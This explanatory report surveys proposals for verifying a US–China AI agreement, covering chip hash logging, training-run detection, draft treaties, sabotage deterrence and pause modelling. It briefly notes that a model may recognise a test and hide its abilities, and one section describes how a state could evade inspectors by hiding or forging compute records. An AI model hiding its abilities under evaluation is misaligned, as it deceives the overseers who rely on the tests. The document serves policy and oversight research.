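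The three presidents apparently discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the first joint meeting of the three countries' leaders. Putin said afterwards that they had talked about its opportunities and threats, according to *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper. Their joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and a future dialogue on nuclear risks.

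That dialogue would be the natural place to discuss AI in nuclear command, a discussion that is most overdue with Russia. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on the order for a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the leadership. It reportedly left the last step to a few officers in a bunker, and Russia is believed to have kept it in service. The United States, Britain, France and China have each publicly endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable pledge, and the five countries could not issue a joint one until it does.

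## Proposals for verifying an AI agreement between rivals

A limit on AI development would probably need inspectors, unlike the 2024 Lima pledge on nuclear launches, because secret cheating could give one side a lead. Researchers, mostly at Western institutions, have been working out how to check compliance if the US–China talks ever moved from warnings to limits.

### What inspectors could check

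*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) bases most of its proposals on chips, because data and algorithms, the other things training needs, are easy to copy and hide. With enough access, inspectors could count a country's chips, find its data centres, reconstruct its large training runs and test its finished models.

Tests of what a model can do come closest to addressing governments' concerns, but they are also the least reliable check. A model may recognise a test and hide its abilities, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI researchers have no agreed method for proving that a model is harmless. Most proposals therefore limit the size of a training run, measured by its total number of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly uses this measure as a stand-in because the science of AI safety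 is too undeveloped to support a better rule.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. Three require visits to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. Two require special chips that report their location or any unauthorised use. A government can use the other five without its rival's permission.

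| Method | What it could reveal | How a cheat could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment and waste heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Informers | Secret sites and projects | Keep the team small and secretive |
| Power monitoring | The electricity use of a large cluster | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs records | A surge in chip imports | Make chips at home, or use old ones |
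| Financial records | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies |

A large data centre would be hard to hide from all five methods at once, but all except informers can show only that it exists. To learn what its chips have computed, inspectors need to get inside or receive trustworthy records. China already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who work alongside its own nuclear regulators. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this as a precedent for AI, but warns that Chinese regulators may lack the independence to enforce a treaty.

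Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that AI inspectors, like nuclear inspectors, would have to watch companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and track items with civilian and military uses across a whole country. Baker concludes that these problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have handled, provided governments prepare in two ways. They need a secure and affordable way to check hardware without exposing private data. They also need a partial verification system, with legal powers already in place, that they could expand quickly once they wanted a real agreement.

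### How chips could record a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early scheme in detail (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). It has four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. It saves a hash, which is a short code calculated from the copy. Any change to the weights would change the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the weights.
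2. The chip's owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the codes and look for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want visitors can send the chips to a neutral site.
4. For each code, the owner must produce a transcript of training that would have led to exactly those weights. The transcript shows how large the run was and whether it broke a rule.

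The copying has to happen at random times, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. A false transcript would be hard to produce, since even one chip's share of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, all of which depend on the training data and settings. Repeating a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much computing as the original, and two runs on real chips seldom match perfectly, so inspectors would have to test parts of the transcript and tolerate small differences.

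### Two calculations

Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations. An H100 chip can in theory perform about 990 trillion operations a second, but training never uses its full capacity, so 400 trillion useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption.

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

That is 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If they used as much power per chip as the Colossus data centre, they would draw about 43 megawatts, as much as 36,000 American households. The government could hardly conceal a site of that size, but it could present it as an ordinary data centre or run the work inside a larger one.

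Now suppose the government has declared 2.9 million chips, so the hidden run uses 1% of them. Inspectors check chips at random, and any chip that took part would reveal the run. Each check has a 99% chance of missing it, so the chance that 300 checks all miss is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The inspectors would therefore find the run about 95% of the time by examining roughly one declared chip in 10,000. Training more slowly with fewer chips would not help the government much. If it used 2,900 chips for 1,000 days, a single round of 300 checks would find the run only 26% of the time, but repeating the checks every 100 days would raise the chance to about 95% over ten rounds.

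Shavit's own estimate is more cautious. If a chip saves a copy only once every ten days on average, about 5% of chips will save none in a month. Copies saved early in a run also don't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped training before reaching the limit, so the scheme reliably catches only runs of at least twice the permitted size. Even so, Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, could police runs of 10^25 operations in a world with 10 million AI chips, with a 90% chance of finding a violation within a month of its end. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number needed rises in proportion to the stock of chips, so 30 million chips would take about 700 inspectors.

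### How to beat the inspectors

Random checks can find only chips on the list. If the 29,000 chips are at an undeclared site, inspectors could examine every declared chip and find nothing. China probably has enough undeclared chips already. The middle estimate is that 140,000 were smuggled into the country in 2024 alone, enough for almost five such runs at once. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason to hide them from inspectors who may report to Washington, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty. In this respect, American export controls have made a later agreement harder to check.

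Better algorithms make cheating harder to detect by reducing the number of chips it requires. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds every year. After two years, the hidden run would need only about 3,200 chips for 100 days, or 0.11% of the declared stock, and 300 checks would have a 28% chance of finding it. Inspectors could make nine times as many checks, but algorithms don't improve at a steady rate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

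Limits on training may also miss progress that comes from running finished models. A laboratory could use thousands of AI agents for AI research, and an inspector who sees only how busy the chips are might mistake this for ordinary customer use.

Finally, a government could forge the logs. Its engineers have unlimited time alone with the chips, and Shavit accepts that they could probably defeat the built-in safeguards, though most physical tampering would leave marks. If the forgery worked on a random half of the chips, 300 checks would still find the run 78% of the time. But a forgery that fools inspectors once will probably fool them on every chip. The checks would then no longer be independent, which the 95% figure requires, and 300 of them would be hardly better than one. Inspectors therefore need evidence besides the logs, such as power records and interviews.

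### Draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California wrote a much fuller draft. They believe AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction, and they want to stop its development until it can be made safe, which could take decades.

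The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover even a new model trained with a third as many operations. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that could later admit other countries. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one, so the chip limit fits the training limits as long as algorithms do not improve.

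To slow algorithmic progress, governments would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or harder to monitor. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They dislike the ban, but argue that without it ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

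The research ban looks like the weakest part of the draft because it would be hard to verify. Satellites could spot a building used for large training runs, but not a researcher working out a better algorithm on paper, and the interviews would have to be intrusive to be of much use. Yet a treaty that limited only chips would weaken every year as algorithms improved.

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) avoids the difficulty by assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. That assumption doesn't hold for Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

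### Two chip industries

Shavit's scheme depended on a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies could install the logging software and record who bought each chip. China's effort to build its own chips undermines the scheme. Nvidia cannot install logging software in Huawei's Ascend processors, and customs records do not cover chips that never cross a border. An agreement would need Huawei's cooperation as well as Nvidia's, and inspectors in Chinese chip factories.

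Each side would also distrust the other's hardware. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden flaws in its H20 chip, and they would be unlikely to welcome an American chip designed to report to foreign inspectors. American officials would have as much reason to doubt a log produced by Huawei. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Even if both sides accepted a new design, replacing enough of the old chips would take years.

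They see more promise in separate devices, for example in the network equipment that connects the chips. These devices can be simple enough for the two countries to make together in an older chip factory, perhaps within months. The devices would save codes, like Shavit's hashes, for all the data passing through them. The owner would later bring the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the codes, run the agreed checks, and release only the result.

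The arrangement is elaborate because a data centre may hold model weights, customers' files and military work, and an inspector with full access could use it to spy. Lawfare, an American publication on security law, notes that cryptographers can already run an agreed program on private data and prove the result without revealing the data. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it.

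*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, proposes that several simple devices from different supply chains repeat the same calculation and that inspectors compare the answers. This would remove the need for a chip that both sides trust. The equipment should fit existing data centres and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

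The draft also deals well with false alarms. A code may fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray hitting a chip. If inspectors excuse every mismatch, a cheat can blame the equipment, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as a violation. The two governments would have to agree in advance how inspectors could demand more evidence and who would decide what had happened.

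Engineers have begun to build some of the proposed verification systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its own trial, which records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200s and recalculates some of the work. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100s where a government-funded team tries to cheat and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo sells its engineering, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Both trials use Nvidia chips, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on Huawei's.

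In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious work. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI weapons, because armies will not let a rival examine the software in their drones. Their forecast for data centres seems technically plausible, but little of that work has started.

Chinese scholars have at least joined the discussion. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by Chinese, American and other authors, examines which safety commitments the two countries could turn into concrete, checkable claims. Lu Chuanying, a co-author, told the 2025 Brookings webinar that he doubted current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence. His participation suggests that Chinese experts can take an interest in verification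 without sharing the fears of Scher and colleagues.

### How long a verified pause could last

Detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly continued, it would at first need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress had come from the leader's discoveries and it would have less and less left to learn from them.

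But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster the follower could catch up. By month 24, it would need less than six months to catch up. Inspectors would have to watch more and more closely to deter it, until monitoring cost more than the pause was worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start.

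These figures are illustrative, since Gan assumes some inputs and takes others from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They also omit the risk that monitoring exposes secrets, which might make a real pause harder to sustain. The general point is more convincing than the numbers, and it raises a difficulty for the AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, which calls for a five-year pause from 2035. An agreement that also limited the production of new chips should last longer, but it would cost both countries' chipmakers a lot of money.

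### Threatening sabotage instead

Some strategists think that rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Each country would hold back from seeking a decisive lead through AI because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert interference with training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

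Deterrence is appealing because it requires no signed agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a treaty without verification ineffective, though they see a use for inspections alongside threats of sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that powerful states would probably make such threats anyway if a rival's AI seemed to endanger their survival, and that governments should make those threats more stable.

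Critics doubt that the threats of sabotage would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear, that nobody can monitor them, and that sabotage might not stop a determined project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a government can see a rival's data centres but can't reliably tell how far its AI has progressed, so it might strike too late or attack a harmless project. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* warns that a confrontation could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be far less clear.

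Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to deterrence. They expect it to slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently. They also warn that if countries protect their projects well against cyberattack and other sabotage, the only deterrent left will be the threat of missiles, which would be very unstable.

Deterrence also requires verification, because a country must find a secret project before it can punish it. But the threat of sabotage makes inspections harder, since a government that fears its declared data centres will become targets has good reason to leave some off the list. A verified agreement also needs a threat behind it, because detection without consequences does not deter cheating, but that threat could be much milder than sabotage. In Gan's model, a government that catches its rival cheating resumes its own development.

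### Slowing down only if China does

In an AP-NORC poll reported in early October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). The usual objection to slowing down is that China would not do the same. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States might pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this an "assurance dilemma", in which each side might accept a deal but cannot be sure the other would keep it.

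How much the reply matters depends on the length of the desired slowdown. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while Gan's model gives about 12 months. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. If these figures are roughly right, the United States could safely take some of that time by itself, but probably not all of it.

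Amodei's plan is similar. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do on its own. This would be an improvement on companies' reports about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that such reports cannot replace outside oversight. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a slower pace. Only the third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, depends on verifying China's compliance.

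In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), written in November, Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In early December he said he would favour a "truly global, verifiable pause" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026), but he put the chances of one at "very low" (International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026).

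In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su is an outside analyst, but the proposed terms would be hard for any Chinese official to defend. Amodei wants Washington to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation on safety, so China would have to open its data centres to inspectors while the United States still restricted which chips those data centres could use.

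Research on verification can start before anyone settles that dispute. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the means to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI's abilities. The two governments could begin by jointly testing whether the methods work on a few racks of Nvidia and Huawei chips that hold no secrets. The test would not commit either country to a limit.
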